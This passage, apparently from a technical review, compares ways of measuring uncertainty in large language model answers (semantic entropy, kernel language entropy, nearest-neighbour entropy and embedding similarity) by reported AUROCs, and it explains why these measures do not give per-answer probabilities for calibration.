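*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) uses a simpler measure. It turns each answer into a vector and defines uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Extra words are less of a problem for this measure. For example, two statements say that mammals are warm-blooded and have hair, and one adds "like humans and dogs". They fail bidirectional entailment but have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

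But contradictory answers can be just as similar, with an average similarity of 0.91 in the test by Hoche and colleagues. If a model gives two such answers five times each, the uncertainty score is only 0.05. Ten paraphrases of one correct answer, with similarities of 0.93, would score 0.07, so a model that always gives the same answer would look less certain than one split between two contradictory answers.

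Li and Du (2026) give the same warning about embeddings in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They multiply embedding similarity by an entailment score and take the square root, so a contradictory pair with an embedding similarity of 0.95 and an entailment score of 0.01 would have a combined similarity of about 0.10. Their method is also for short answers.

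### How they compare with semantic entropy

The next table gives AUROCs from three sets of tests. The first row covers five question sets. The other two rows give the range, across models, of the average AUROC over five question sets.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Nearest-neighbour entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and colleagues: Llama 2 70B Chat, full sentences | 0.62–0.77 | 0.71–0.87 | not tested |
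| Zhao and colleagues: four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, one concise sentence | 0.63–0.78 | 0.69–0.81 | not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues: six models, briefest possible answers | 0.78–0.82 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |

Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy in the first two tests but not in the third. The prompts may explain this, since very short answers leave less room for partial similarity. Across all sixty pairings of model and question set that Nikitin and colleagues tested, the gain was clear for models trained to follow instructions but marginal for base models. Even in the first row, P(True) was within 0.02 of kernel language entropy on four of the five question sets.

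Nearest-neighbour entropy outperformed semantic entropy for all six models, though only by 0.01 to 0.04. The gain may have little to do with nearest neighbours. When τ is large, the formula ranks questions almost exactly by average similarity, yet raising τ from 1 to 100 lowered the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.002, to 0.830. A separate baseline using average word overlap scored 0.79 for the same model. At τ = 100, the two methods should score nearly the same if they measure overlap in the same way, so some of the gain may come from differences in how the researchers computed the similarities.

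The gap was wider on one-sentence summaries and email subject lines written by Phi-3-mini. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much average quality rose as they removed the most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than random removal and 1 is ideal. Count-based semantic entropy scored 0.37, kernel language entropy 0.56 and nearest-neighbour entropy 0.64. The scores on translations were much closer, at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues did not test paragraphs.

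Grewal and colleagues found that average similarity matched or beat semantic entropy for three models on three question sets. On one set, with the best cut-off for each method, average similarity accepted 74% to 78% of the right answers, compared with 56% to 67% for semantic entropy. But it accepted more of the wrong answers too, 22% to 33% compared with 17% to 23%. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as right if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3.

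### No probability for each answer

All these similarity measures give one number per question and no probability for each answer, so you can't use them to compute a Brier loss, a log loss or a total variation distance, or to check calibration over answers. Zhao and colleagues state that their score is not a probability of being correct.

The eigenvalues used in kernel language entropy look like probabilities, but they belong to combinations of answers rather than to individual answers. In the example with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. The two answers have identical roles in the kernel, so there is no reason to assign 0.75 to one and 0.25 to the other.

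An average of partial similarities is also no longer connected to the Brier loss because, unlike the share of matching pairs, it isn't an unbiased estimate of Σ P(c)².

An evaluator can turn an uncertainty score into a confidence by measuring how often the model is right at each level of the score. This requires questions with known answers. The resulting confidence is the probability that the model's chosen answer is correct, which is enough for the ECE or a yes-or-no Brier loss. But the method doesn't give the probabilities of the other answers.

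For short answers, the evaluator can use a similarity score to flag uncertain questions and cluster shares to calculate the scores that need probabilities. For long answers, the claim-by-claim method clusters the answers to each question about a claim separately, so every question has its own small answer space. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues clusters only four texts per question, the original claim and three new answers, so the shares can only be multiples of 0.25. This is too coarse for estimating probabilities. Including the original claim also gives its cluster a share of at least 0.25, even if no new answer agrees with it. To estimate probabilities, an evaluator should leave the original claim out of the count and draw more than three new answers.
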